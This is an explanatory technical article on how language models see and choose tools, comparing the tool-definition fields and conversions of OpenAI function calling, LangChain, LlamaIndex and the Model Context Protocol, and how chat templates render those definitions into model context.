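# How language models see and choose tools: function calling, LangChain, LlamaIndex and the Model Context Protocol

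## What a tool call is and what the model knows about a tool

A tool call is a short piece of structured text in which a large language model names an external function and supplies values for its inputs. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, take in text and produce more text, so they need a separate program to check today's weather, send an email or query a database. If the model's output contains a request in an agreed format, that program can read it, do the work and return the result to the model as text. Developers call this arrangement tool use, tool calling or function calling, and the terms are mostly interchangeable.

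A tool is any outside functionality that a model can ask a program to run, such as a weather lookup, a calculator or a company's refund system. The program that holds the conversation with the model and runs the tools is the host. It can be a chat application, a coding assistant or a fifty-line script. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page for developers who build on Claude, states that the model never runs anything on its own. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* also leaves execution to the application. For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic's own servers run the code and the developer's application receives only the outcome, but the model still only writes the request.

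### The loop in five steps

Suppose a user asks an assistant "What is the weather in Paris?" and the host has one tool, get_weather. OpenAI's developer guide uses this example and divides the exchange into five steps.

In step 1 the host sends the model the user's question together with a list of tool definitions. A tool definition is the record that presents a tool to a model. For get_weather it could look like this:

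```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Get the current weather for a city.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The city and its country, e.g. Paris, France"
      },
      "units": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"],
        "description": "Scale for the temperature"
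      }
    },
    "required": ["location", "units"]
  }
}
```

In step 2 the model returns a tool call where an answer would otherwise stand. Stripped of some packaging, it contains an identifier, the name of the tool and a value for each argument:

```json
{
  "call_id": "call_1",
  "name": "get_weather",
  "arguments": { "location": "Paris, France", "units": "celsius" }
}
```

Nothing has happened in the world yet. In step 3 the host reads the call, finds its own function of that name and runs it with the two values. The function might query a meteorological service or read a thermometer on a roof. In step 4 the host makes a second request to the model. It contains the earlier material (the definition, the question and the call) and adds the result, with the identifier that ties it to the call:

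```json
{
  "call_id": "call_1",
  "output": { "temperature": 25, "unit": "C" }
}
```

In step 5 the model writes its reply to the user: "It is 25 °C in Paris right now." If it had produced another tool call instead, the host would have gone back to step 3. Lambert writes the whole loop in about ten lines of Python in *Tool Use and Function Calling*, a chapter of his textbook on training language models. The program sends the messages to the model. If the response contains no tool calls, the program returns the text and stops. Otherwise it runs each call, appends the results to the messages and starts again. Every pass adds at least one round trip to the model, which is why Anthropic advises against tools for light tasks that the model can do from its training alone.

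### Reading the definition

A tool's definition has three parts that matter here. The call must repeat the tool's name, because the host uses it to find the right code. The description describes in natural language what the tool does and when the model should use it. The argument schema is a machine-readable list of the tool's inputs, which OpenAI labels "parameters" and other protocols label differently.

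Developers write the argument schema in JSON Schema. JSON is a common notation for data as labelled values, and JSON Schema is a standard vocabulary for specifying the structure a piece of JSON must have. In the example, the outer "type": "object" means that the arguments arrive as a set of labelled values. "properties" lists the labels, location and units, and gives each its own schema. Both are of type "string", meaning text, and "enum" restricts units to one of two listed values. Properties are optional by default, so the "required" list names the arguments that a call must include.

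Each argument also has a field description, such as "Scale for the temperature", which the schema does not enforce. According to JSON Schema's *Annotations* page, "description" belongs to a group of keywords that describe parts of a schema and are not strictly for validation. A program that checks calls against the schema would reject "kelvin" as a value for units, because the enum excludes it, but would accept "the city with the Eiffel Tower" as a location, even if the field description specifies a different format. Field descriptions, like the description of the tool as a whole, have an effect only through the model that reads them.

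### What the model does not see

The model does not see a tool's code. Claude receives the schema the developer wrote and the result the developer's program returned, and Anthropic states that it never receives the implementation. The main worked example in OpenAI's guide illustrates this, probably unintentionally. It is a tool named get_horoscope, described as returning today's horoscope for an astrological sign, but the function returns the same prediction for every sign, that next Tuesday you will befriend a baby otter. A model cannot tell from the definition whether the function does this or consults a real astrologer's database. It has no results to go on when it first chooses the tool, though the result of that call stays in the conversation and gives it a little evidence for later choices.

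Price, speed, reliability and past success are also missing from what the model sees. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined four common ways of giving tools to models: OpenAI's function calling; LangChain and LlamaIndex, two open-source libraries for building applications on language models; and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting hosts to tools. It found that in all four the model sees a tool's name, description and argument schema. The current MCP specification also allows a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations about the tool's behaviour. It has no field for what a call costs or how often calls fail, and it requires hosts to treat the annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted source.

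Facts of this kind reach the model when someone writes them into the text. The MCP specification recommends this in one case: if a server deletes shopping baskets after a day, the developer should state that limit in the description of the tool that creates them, so that the model sees it before creating one. A developer could also write that a call costs two cents or succeeds 99 times in 100, but the model cannot tell from the text whether that is true. Faghih and colleagues regard this as the root of the problem, because a description is "entirely decoupled" from what the tool does and the model has nothing more reliable to use. They propose a separate channel of information about how a tool has behaved in past use.

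A model's information about a tool comes only from the text in front of it, with one exception. For a few common jobs, such as running shell commands and editing files, Anthropic publishes fixed tool schemas and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with those exact schemas. Anthropic reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing. Some of what Claude has learned about them is therefore in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than in the tool definitions. Developers define the great majority of tools themselves, and for those the model has to rely on the text.

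### Whether, which and with what arguments

A model "chooses" a tool when it produces text containing that tool's name. The word covers three decisions: whether to call any tool, which tool to call, and what arguments to give. Each can go wrong independently, and an experiment on one may reveal little about the others.

In the Paris example, the model could answer without calling a tool, either by saying that it has no access to live weather or by guessing from the season. Hosts can also control whether the model calls a tool. By default, OpenAI's interface lets the model make no call, one call or several, but the developer can require at least one call, require a particular tool or forbid calls. The model has to choose between tools when it has several candidate tools, meaning tools whose definitions are in its context when it chooses. If it had both get_weather and get_forecast, a question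 about "the weather in Paris today" could reasonably lead to either.

The model often has to infer arguments that the question doesn't state. The user in Paris never mentioned a temperature scale, but the schema requires one, so the model has to supply "celsius" from general knowledge about France. In an example from Google's guide, a user asks for the lights at "a romantic level", and the model calls a lighting tool with brightness 25 and the colour setting "warm". The field description contains only the range for brightness, 0 to 100.

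In an early experiment, *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model of 6.7 billion parameters to use five tools, including a question-answering system, a calculator and a calendar. On a test that asked it to complete statements with a missing fact, the model consulted the question-answering system in 98.1% of cases, used a different tool in 0.7% and used none in 1.2%. It therefore rarely erred in deciding whether to call a tool or which one to use, but the test conditions helped. The researchers had disabled the Wikipedia search tool, the closest alternative for such questions. They also let the model begin a call whenever the opening marker of a call was among its ten most likely next tokens (the units of text that a model produces one at a time), whereas ordinary decoding would have required the marker to be the most likely. These figures don't measure how well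 the model phrased its questions to the tool.

Arguments can matter a lot even when the choice of tool is hardly in doubt. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave a model a search tool that returned the opening of a Wikipedia page if the model supplied the page's exact name. They reviewed a sample of the model's wrong answers by hand and attributed 23% to searches that returned no results or no useful information. Choosing a different tool would not have helped, because search was the only way to open a page.

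Lambert notes that evaluations now commonly score the tool name and the arguments separately. Training can also separate the decisions. Worked examples teach format and selection, while a later stage that compares better and worse attempts can improve the decision whether to call a tool or answer directly. Some evaluations combine the decisions in one score. Faghih and colleagues count a tool as correctly used only if the model calls it at least once with the right arguments and never with wrong ones. A rise in that score could in principle come from any of the three decisions, so a reader has to look at the design of the experiment to see which one changed.

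### From prompts to protocols

Tool descriptions began as lines in a prompt. In October 2022 Yao and colleagues taught a large model three actions (search, look up, finish) without changing its weights, by placing worked examples before each question. The question-answering prompts printed with the paper contain only such examples, but the prompt in the released code, which buxianchen (2024) reproduces, also opens with a list of the actions and a line on what each one does. LangChain turned that kind of list into a general interface. *Agents* (2022), a LangChain documentation page from that November, describes a ready-made agent that picks its tool "based solely on the tool's description" and requires every tool to have one. In February 2023 Schick and colleagues instead trained a model to use tools. They had the model insert possible calls into ordinary text, ran those calls, kept the ones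 whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on the text with those calls included. Its knowledge of the five tools was then in its weights, so it needed no descriptions when it answered, but adding a sixth tool would have required more training.

OpenAI combined the two approaches on 13 June 2023. *Function calling and other API updates* (OpenAI, 2023) explains that the company had trained two of its models to detect when a question needs a function and to respond with JSON that fits the function's signature. The models learned this general skill in training but received the particular tools as text with each request, so a developer could add a tool by writing a definition. The programmer Simon Willison linked the new feature to the ReAct pattern on the day of its release, in *13th June 2023* (Willison, 2023). Developers still had to build a separate connection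 for every outside system. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) on 25 November 2024 to replace those connectors with one open standard, according to *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (Anthropic, 2024). A developer writes an MCP server, a program that offers tools, and any host that supports the protocol can obtain the definitions and call the tools, so the person who writes a tool's description may not know the person who builds the host.

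A model choosing a tool reads each tool's name, description and argument schema, and it reads the tools in some order. LangChain's early documentation and the paper by Faghih and colleagues, written two and a half years apart, both describe the model as choosing by the description alone, which cannot be quite right. How much does the description affect the choice, compared with the name, the schema and the order?

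## How four protocols fill in the same three fields

OpenAI function calling, LangChain, LlamaIndex and MCP all present a tool through a name, a description and an argument schema, but they get them from different places. Developers who work directly with OpenAI's interface write them as JSON. LangChain and LlamaIndex usually copy them from a Python function, whose author may have written the words for other programmers. An MCP host receives them from a server. This complicates comparing the fields, because a sentence that one system puts in the description can end up in another system's schema.

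| System | Name | Description | Argument schema | Who usually writes the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | `name` | `description` | `parameters` | The application's developer, as JSON |
| LangChain | `name` | `description` | `args_schema`, with its arguments listed under `args` | The author of a Python function, through its name, docstring and type hints |
| LlamaIndex | `name` | `description` | `fn_schema` | The author of a Python function; for document search, the application's developer |
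| MCP | `name` | `description` (optional) | `inputSchema` | The MCP server's developer |

### OpenAI

A function definition in OpenAI's current guide has five fields. The two beyond the common three are "type", which is always "function", and "strict", a switch that holds the model's calls to the schema. The weather tool looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Get the current weather for a city.",
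  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The city and its country, e.g. Paris, France"
      },
      "units": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"],
        "description": "Scale for the temperature"
      }
    },
    "required": ["location", "units"],
    "additionalProperties": false
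  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The line `"additionalProperties": false` forbids arguments the schema does not list. The Responses API, which GPT-6 Astra requires for tool calling, uses this layout. OpenAI's older Chat Completions API puts everything except `"type"` inside an object named `"function"`.

Developers can also group tools into namespaces such as crm, billing or shipping. OpenAI recommends this when similar tools serve different systems, for example one search tool for customer records and another for support tickets. Each namespace has its own description. For tools that the model loads only after a search, OpenAI advises keeping the namespace description short and putting detailed guidance in each function's description.

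Some OpenAI tools lack one of the three fields. The guide shows helper functions that build a definition from a typed object in Python or JavaScript, and its weather examples for them include a name and a field description but no tool description. OpenAI's "custom tools" have a name and a description but no JSON Schema, because the model sends them free text, such as Python code. A developer can restrict that text with a formal grammar. In the guide's example, the description of a timestamp tool mentions a 24-hour format, but the grammar accepts only hours from 1 to 12 followed by AM or PM. If the description was meant to tell the model how to write the time, it is wrong, and the interface does not check whether the description matches the grammar.

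### LangChain

LangChain builds the definition from code. The developer writes an ordinary Python function and puts "@tool", a decorator, on the line above it:

```python
from typing import Literal
from langchain.tools import tool

@tool
def get_weather(location: str, units: Literal["celsius", "fahrenheit"]) -> str:
    """Get the current weather for a city.

    Args:
        location: The city and its country, e.g. Paris, France
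        units: Scale for the temperature
    """
    ...
```

LangChain takes the tool's name from the function's name and its schema from the type hints, the notes after each colon in the function's first line that state what kind of value an argument takes. Python programmers document a function for each other in its docstring, the text between triple quotation marks. According to LangChain's current guide, *Tools*, the docstring becomes the tool's description by default.

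Whether the notes on the arguments go into the description or the schema depends on a setting. LangChain's *tool*, the reference page for the decorator, lists an option named parse_docstring that copies those notes into the schema as field descriptions. It is off by default. With the option off, the weather function produces this definition in OpenAI's older layout, apart from differences in spacing:

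```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "function": {
    "name": "get_weather",
    "description": "Get the current weather for a city.\n\nArgs:\n    location: The city and its country, e.g. Paris, France\n    units: Scale for the temperature",
    "parameters": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "location": { "type": "string" },
        "units": { "type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"] }
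      },
      "required": ["location", "units"]
    }
  }
}
```

The model still gets the whole docstring, but all of it is in the tool's description, and the arguments have no descriptions of their own. With the option on, the tool's description contains only the docstring's first sentence, and each argument gets its own description. In LangChain 0.3, the conversion code also split the docstring this way if the developer passed it a function without the decorator. Two programs could therefore send the same function to the same model with its text in different fields.

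A developer can override the docstring by passing a description to the decorator. If both are missing, LangChain uses the description from a separately written schema. The guide's calculator example has the docstring "Evaluate mathematical expressions" and the override "Performs arithmetic calculations. Use this for any math problems." The override adds an instruction about when to use the tool, which a programmer reading the code would hardly need.

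The same guide uses a get_weather example to show two alternative ways to define complex inputs. One version of the schema uses Pydantic, a Python library for describing data. It restricts the units to Celsius or Fahrenheit, describes every argument and requires only the location. The other version, in plain JSON Schema, accepts any text as units, describes none of the arguments and requires all three. The function and its docstring are identical in both, but a model would get quite different instructions about the arguments.

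LangChain's first agents managed without an argument schema. One had the type name "zero-shot-react-description": zero-shot because its prompt contained no worked examples, and react after the ReAct pattern. Its prompt listed each tool on a line with its name and description:

```text
get_weather: Get the current weather for a city.
```

In LangChain, the model wrote the tool's name on one line and the input on the next. The decorator in the source from that period accepted only functions that took a single string and had a docstring, so the city and a user's preference for Celsius would have had to go in the same string. According to the documentation, the model chose a tool by its description alone, even though the name appeared on the same line as the description. In comments in a later version of the source, LangChain's developers asked for a name that "clearly communicates its purpose",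 which suggests that they expected names to matter too.

LangChain still handles tools that take a single string. Supermodel Tools' *_format_tool_to_openai_function()*, a listing of LangChain's source from February 2026, shows that such a tool is sent to OpenAI with one argument named `__arg1`, which a comment in the code calls "a hack". Neither the name nor the schema indicates what the argument should contain, so that information has to go in the tool's description.

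In current LangChain programs, the `bind_tools` method attaches tools to a model and converts them to the provider's format. For OpenAI's format, the conversion function is `convert_to_openai_tool`, which accepts LangChain tools, plain functions, Pydantic classes, and definitions in Anthropic's or Amazon Bedrock's format. Since version 0.3.16, the description and parameters have been optional, and only the name is guaranteed to appear in the output.

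### LlamaIndex

LlamaIndex can turn the same Python function into a tool with `FunctionTool.from_defaults(get_weather)`. The resulting object includes a `ToolMetadata` record with four fields: `description`, `name`, `fn_schema` and `return_direct`. The `return_direct` field controls whether the tool's result goes straight to the user without the model rewriting it. In LlamaIndex's source, only `description` is required, and `name` can be missing until some part of the program reads it.

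LlamaIndex's *Tools*, the guide for developers, gives the docstring as the default description. The code printed in LlamaIndex's *Function* does slightly more, because it puts the function's name and signature on a line above the docstring. For the weather function the description begins:

```text
get_weather(location: str, units: Literal['celsius', 'fahrenheit']) -> str
Get the current weather for a city.
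```

The model therefore receives the tool's name, the names of its arguments and the two permitted units twice, in their own fields and again in the description. A researcher who tested how much names matter by editing only the name field of the finished definition would leave the old name in the description, and could underestimate the effect.

LlamaIndex also copies notes on the arguments from the docstring into the schema. It recognises the form "location (str): ..." but not "location: ...", the form in LangChain's guide, so the docstring above would give LlamaIndex no field descriptions. If the author added the types in brackets, the model would receive each note twice, because the complete docstring stays in the description. The guide offers a tidier method, which is to attach the field description to the type hint.

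The guide says that the choice of tool and the arguments "rely strongly" on the tool's name and on the descriptions of its purpose and arguments, but it gives no measurements.

Both libraries can hide arguments from the model. LangChain leaves out of the schema any argument that carries information about the running program, such as the user's identity. LlamaIndex leaves out arguments whose values the developer has fixed in advance, so a host that already has a user's preferred temperature scale could supply the units and let the model fill in only the location. OpenAI recommends the same for its own interface. For example, if the program already has an order number from an earlier menu, the refund tool should not include it as an argument for the model to fill in.

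LlamaIndex's second kind of tool, QueryEngineTool, is for document search. It wraps a query engine, which answers questions from a collection of documents. The developer writes the name and description by hand, for example "paris_climate" and "Answers questions about past weather in Paris", because there is no purpose-built function to copy them from. The default schema has a single string argument named input. Ten such tools for ten cities would have the same schema, so a model could tell them apart only by their names and descriptions.

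LlamaIndex's router, which sends a question to one of several query engines, gives the model even less information. Its selector shows the model a numbered list of the engines' descriptions, without tool names or argument schemas, and asks for the number of the best match. Of the arrangements in this section, the router comes closest to a choice by description alone, though the model still sees the descriptions in some order.

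### The Model Context Protocol

MCP defines the messages in which a host learns about tools and calls them. Both kinds use JSON-RPC, a simple convention for requesting an operation from another program in JSON. The host sends a request with the method "tools/list", and the server replies with its definitions. Under the revision of 28 July 2026, a reply for the weather tool could be:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
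  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [
      {
        "name": "get_weather",
        "title": "City weather",
        "description": "Get the current weather for a city.",
        "inputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "location": {
              "type": "string",
              "description": "The city and its country, e.g. Paris, France"
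            },
            "units": {
              "type": "string",
              "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"],
              "description": "Scale for the temperature"
            }
          },
          "required": ["location", "units"]
        },
        "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
      }
    ],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "public"
  }
}
```

The last two fields tell the host that it may keep the list for 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes, and that the list contains nothing specific to one user. When the model chooses the tool, the host sends a "tools/call" request:

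```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 8,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_weather",
    "arguments": { "location": "Paris, France", "units": "celsius" }
  }
}
```

A real request also includes metadata giving the protocol version and the host's capabilities. MCP's developers explain in their announcement of the July revision that each request is now self-contained, so any copy of a server can answer it. The example from Model Context Protocol (2026) repeats the tool's name in a header outside the JSON.

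The official Model Context Protocol schema gives a tool eight fields, and only two of them are compulsory. Five have no counterpart in an OpenAI function definition:

| MCP field | Compulsory | Content | OpenAI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| `name` | Yes | The identifier that a call must repeat | `name` |
| `title` | No | A name for display to people | None |
| `description` | No | What the tool does | `description` |
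| `icons` | No | Images for the user interface | None |
| `inputSchema` | Yes | The arguments, in JSON Schema | `parameters` |
| `outputSchema` | No | The structure of the result, in JSON Schema | None |
| `annotations` | No | Hints about the tool's behaviour | None |
| `_meta` | No | Further metadata for programs | None |

The description is optional in MCP, although LangChain's early agents and LlamaIndex's router depend on it. It was already optional before the July revision. Docs.rs' *Struct Tool*, which documents a Rust version of the November 2025 schema, also lists only the name and inputSchema as required. According to the official schema, hosts can use the description to improve a model's understanding, "like a 'hint' to the model". A tool may therefore reach the model without a description, either because the server's developer wrote none or because the host did not pass it on.

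The annotations are for the host. They include another display title and four true-or-false values for whether the tool only reads data, whether it may destroy data, whether repeating a call has no further effect, and whether the tool deals with an open set of outside systems. If a developer leaves these values out, the host should cautiously assume that the tool can change and destroy data, that a repeated call may have a further effect, and that the tool may reach outside systems. The weather tool's `"readOnlyHint": true` corrects the most misleading of these assumptions.

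The Model Context Protocol specification recommends tool names of 1 to 128 characters, using only unaccented letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. Names are case-sensitive. A name should be unique within its server, but two servers can each offer a tool named "search", and a host connected to both could not tell which tool a call referred to. The specification advises hosts to distinguish them, for example by adding a prefix that identifies the server. The host has to choose the prefix itself because the names servers report for themselves may also be the same. The model then sees a name like "meteo_get_weather", which the host has to change back to "get_weather" before sending the call to the server.

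Servers should also return their tools in the same order each time, unless the set has changed, so that hosts and model providers can reuse earlier work. The specification has no rule about which tool should come first or how a host should combine lists from several servers. A long list can arrive in several pages, and the model can't choose tools on pages that the host does not fetch.

### What changes between the server and the model

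These systems often work together in one application. Suppose a weather company runs an MCP server, and another developer builds an assistant with LangChain on an OpenAI model. MCP carries the tool's definition from the server to the assistant. LangChain turns the definition into its own tool object, then converts that into OpenAI's format. OpenAI's interface accepts the JSON and delivers it to the model as text. Each conversion can drop or alter part of what the weather company wrote. The model's tool call returns to the server by the same route.

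The title, icons, output schema and annotations are the easiest to lose in conversion, because OpenAI's function format has no fields for them. Losing the title and icons hardly matters, because they are meant for people. The output schema might have shown that temperatures are returned in Celsius. After the conversion, the model gets that information only if someone has also put it in the description, where OpenAI advises developers to explain what a function's output represents.

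Differences in field names can do more damage. MCP calls the argument schema "inputSchema", Anthropic calls it "input_schema" and OpenAI calls it "parameters". The converter in LangChain's 0.3 series recognised Anthropic's name and changed it. If a developer passed it a raw MCP definition, however, the converter would treat it as an OpenAI function, keep the name and description, and drop "inputSchema" without raising an error. The model would then receive a weather tool with no arguments. Developers can avoid this by using LangChain's separate MCP adapters.

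Rules inside the schema can also be lost. MCP's official schema page includes a tool named find_resource that takes either an identifier or a name. The schema sets this rule with the JSON Schema keyword "oneOf", which requires exactly one of the listed conditions to hold. When LlamaIndex prepares a schema for a provider, it keeps only five top-level keywords: type, properties, required, definitions and $defs. It drops "oneOf", so the model would see two optional arguments and could reasonably send both or neither. Either call would be invalid under the original schema. Llama Stack, Meta's open-source framework, has had a similar problem. *feat(tools)!: substantial clean up of "Tool" related datatypes*, a note on a change to its code, describes a "lossy conversion" of the full JSON Schema in MCP definitions.

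Some changes to a schema do not affect its meaning. For example, a schema can define a structure once and refer to it in several places, and LangChain's 0.3 converter replaced each reference with the full structure, which made the text longer. OpenAI's Responses API also tries to adapt a schema to strict mode if the developer has not set that option, so the schema may differ from what the developer sent even when no framework is used.

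According to a comment in LlamaIndex's source, OpenAI accepts only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens in function names, so LlamaIndex replaces every other character with an underscore. MCP's example of a valid name, "admin.tools.list", becomes "admin_tools_list". If a server also had a tool named "admin_tools_list", the two names would collide, although MCP treats them as distinct.

The prefix that distinguishes one server's tools from another's can make a tool unusable by making its name too long, and the server's developer may never learn why. *Why are Google Search Console MCP Tools Failing*, a thread from users of the integration service Pipedream, describes a provider that rejected tool names above 64 characters, half of what MCP allows. One name had about 53 visible characters but counted as 72, apparently because software along the way had added a prefix of about 19.

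OpenAI's interface has rejected tool descriptions for exceeding a limit of 1,024 characters. In *Improve Tool Schema Documentation*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports this error for a description of 1,239 characters and complains that the documentation did not mention a maximum. Another thread there, *Tool calling API upgrade*, contains the same error for a description of 1,090 characters. OpenAI's current guide still gives no figure and suggests shorter descriptions only to save tokens, so developers cannot tell from it whether the limit still applies. The MCP specification sets no maximum length for descriptions.

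LlamaIndex itself enforces the 1,024-character limit. Its method for producing an OpenAI definition raises an error if the description is longer, with advice to shorten the text or move it to the prompt. The signature that LlamaIndex adds by default counts towards the total. The library's own components can exceed the limit. A worked example in LlamaIndex's documentation shows the error for a tool that plans queries across three other tools.

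The check has also affected people who were not using OpenAI. In *Hey all, I recently updated llama-index-*, a question on LlamaIndex's community site, a developer running Claude through Amazon Bedrock found that a working tool failed after an update because its description was too long. The reply explained that some packages for other providers used the OpenAI conversion internally, and that their maintainers had since updated them to skip the check.

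## How tool definitions become text in the model's context

A language model's only input is a sequence of tokens, so it has no separate input for tools. When a host sends tool definitions to OpenAI or Anthropic as JSON, software on the server converts them and writes them into the same sequence as the developer's instructions and the user's question, a step called rendering.

OpenAI states in its developer guide that it adds function definitions to the system message, in a syntax the model learned in training. The system message is text, normally hidden from users, that starts a conversation and sets the model's general behaviour. The guide does not show the syntax, so outsiders do not know exactly what text GPT-6 Astra or the company's other hosted models receive. hamel.dev's *Function prompts* (2025) suggests that the hosted models of January 2025 used a layout much like the one below,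 but OpenAI has not confirmed it. The company has published the syntax for gpt-oss, two models it released in August 2025 with weights anyone can download.

### One tool in three renderings

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a format named harmony. Special tokens, which are markers reserved for this purpose, show where each message begins and ends and who wrote it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) prints a complete input with three messages. The system message gives the model's identity, the date and the amount of reasoning wanted. The developer message contains the developer's instructions, followed by the tools. The user's question about the weather comes last. In this layout, the tools part of the developer message for the Paris example would be:

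```typescript
# Tools

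## functions

namespace functions {

// Get the current weather for a city.
type get_weather = (_: {
// The city and its country, e.g. Paris, France
location: string,
// Scale for the temperature
units: "celsius" | "fahrenheit",
}) => any;

} // namespace functions
```

The syntax imitates the programming language TypeScript. Each tool becomes a function type with its arguments between braces, and "=> any" means that the result can have any structure. Harmony puts the descriptions of the tool and its fields on lines that start with two slashes. In TypeScript, such lines are comments, which the computer skips, but the model reads them along with everything else.

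Harmony replaces the "required" list with a question mark after the name of each optional argument. Neither argument here has one, so the model must supply both values. In OpenAI's example, the temperature scale is optional, and its default value appears in a comment at the end of the line. A tool without arguments takes up little room. On its page for the harmony library, OpenAI shows a tool that finds the user's location as one comment and one short line of code.

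Anthropic documents the order of the parts in Claude's prompt but not the finished text. *Define tools* describes a special system prompt that Anthropic's interface builds whenever a request includes tools. The prompt begins with a statement that Claude has tools for answering the user's question, followed by formatting instructions, including a note to write lists and objects in JSON and simple values as they are. The tool definitions follow in JSON Schema, then the developer's own system prompt, and finally the "tool configuration". Anthropic shows the formatting instructions and the definitions only as placeholders. A developer can infer that Claude reads something close to the JSON in the request, but can't determine its spacing, the order of its labels or whether Anthropic adds anything to each definition.

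Anthropic's format also has an optional field, `input_examples`, that puts sample arguments into the prompt beside the schema. For the weather tool, the sample `{"location": "Paris, France", "units": "celsius"}` would show Claude the expected format for a location without explaining it in words.

Companies that release a model's weights usually release its renderer too, in the form of a chat template. This is a script that turns a list of messages and tools into the text on which the model was trained. One example is *chat_template.jinja*, a template for the GLM-5 series of open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai. It opens a system message with the heading "Tools" and tells the model that it may call functions to help with the user's request. Then it prints each tool as a line of JSON:

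```json
{"name": "get_weather", "description": "Get the current weather for a city.", "parameters": {"type": "object", "properties": {"location": {"type": "string", "description": "The city and its country, e.g. Paris, France"}, "units": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"], "description": "Scale for the temperature"}}, "required": ["location", "units"], "additionalProperties": false}}
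```

Instructions on how to write a call come after the tool list, and the developer's system message comes after the instructions. The script lists the tools in the order the host supplies them, so the model reads them in that order.

A renderer can also change the order inside a definition. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its 2026 model Kimi K3 without a chat template because the model's format is in Python code. On the company's page for the model, a contributor who converted that code into a template reports that it sorts the labels of each definition alphabetically at every level. A tool's "description" therefore comes before its "name" in K3's context, and its arguments are in alphabetical order even if the developer put the most important one first. Harmony also puts the description first, in a comment above the type. In the GLM template, the name comes first if the developer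 wrote it first.

### Which fields reach the model

The name, the description and the main content of the argument schema survive in all three renderings. The treatment of the rest varies:

| Part of the definition | gpt-oss, run with vLLM | GLM-5 series | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes, as the name of a type | Yes, as JSON | Yes |
| Description | Yes, as a comment | Yes, as JSON | Yes |
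| Field descriptions | Yes, as comments | Yes, as JSON | Yes, in the schema |
| Permitted values | Yes, with bars between them | Yes, as JSON | Yes, in the schema |
| Required arguments | Yes, by the lack of a question mark | Yes, as a list | Yes, in the schema |
| `additionalProperties` | No counterpart in OpenAI's examples | Yes, as JSON | Probably, in the schema |
| `strict` | No | No | Not documented |
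| Sample arguments | No | Only if the host attaches them | Yes |
| MCP title, icons, output schema and annotations | No | Only if the host leaves them attached | No listed fields for them |

The gpt-oss column depends on the software that runs the model as well as on harmony. vLLM is an open-source program for running models on a server. Its gpt-oss code, documented in *harmony_utils*, passes only each tool's name, description and parameters to the harmony renderer. If a host attached an MCP title or annotations to the definition, this code would drop them.

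The GLM template is much less selective. It prints every top-level entry in a definition except "strict" and "defer_loading" (which marks a deferred tool). If the weather tool's MCP definition reached the template with its annotations intact, the prompt would include its "readOnlyHint" value of true, its title and the address of its icon. Neighbouring releases can filter these entries differently. A comparison by Wen, in *[DON'T MERGE] compare GLM-5.1 and GLM-5 chat_template*, shows 20 added and 51 deleted lines between the two templates, and the deleted lines include the function that filters these entries.

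A host that converts MCP definitions to a provider's function format normally passes on only the description, the input schema and the name, perhaps with its server prefix. The host can still use the annotations itself, for example to determine whether to ask the user before a call that might delete something. An MCP server can also supply general instructions for using its tools, which the host can add to the prompt.

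The user and the model may therefore get quite different presentations of the same tool. A user approving a call might see "City weather" beside a picture of a cloud, while the model receives the name "meteo_get_weather" and a description that the interface may never display. If that description contains something odd, the user has no reason to suspect it.

### When the text differs from the training

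A model learns to use tools in one syntax and can do badly in another. OpenAI warns on its harmony page that gpt-oss will not work correctly without the harmony format. Developers who reach the model through someone else's interface can ignore this, OpenAI says, because the server handles the formatting, but they then depend on the server to do it correctly.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a case in which it did not. In an initial test of Kimi K2, the predecessor of K3, vLLM successfully parsed only 218 tool calls out of more than 1,200 potential ones. The post traces the failures to three incompatibilities between the model's chat template and vLLM. A developer who saw only the results might well have started rewriting the tool descriptions, which would not have repaired any of the three.

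The successor, K3, also had problems. The contributor on Moonshot AI's page compared the official K3 code with a template that another group had uploaded within hours of the release, and the two produced different text in every conversation that included tools. The official code also skips, without raising an error, messages labelled "developer", the label that OpenAI's interface now prefers for a developer's instructions. If a developer used such a message to explain when to call get_weather, K3 would not receive the explanation.

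Users discussing gpt-oss-120b on its download page found that OpenAI's harmony guide, the software library and the chat template disagreed about how to write earlier replies and tool calls back into a conversation. An OpenAI employee confirmed that the guide was wrong about the marker that ends an earlier reply. These differences concern the conversation's history more than the tool definitions, but the model reads both in the same sequence.

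The position of the definitions may matter too. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) reports that the smaller gpt-oss model did not reliably call tools for exploring a codebase when they were defined in the developer message, where OpenAI's documentation puts function tools. When the definitions were in the system message instead, the model called the directory-listing tool 98.6% of the time on prompts that invited it to explore the code, compared with 29.4% when the prompt contained no definitions at all. Against the same baseline, use of the search tool on search prompts rose from 3.8% to 58.8%, and use of the file-opening tool on prompts about reading code rose from 1.2% to 21.2%.

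Those baselines measure the effect of having a definition. Mavrin gives no rates for the developer message, so the size of the effect of position is unknown. His tools were also unusual in that the model sometimes called them when they hadn't been defined, which suggests that it was trained on them. According to OpenAI's model card, developers turn on gpt-oss's built-in tools, such as web browsing, in the system prompt and define their own functions in the developer message. The model may have been trained with Mavrin's tools defined in the system prompt. If so, moving get_weather there might not help.

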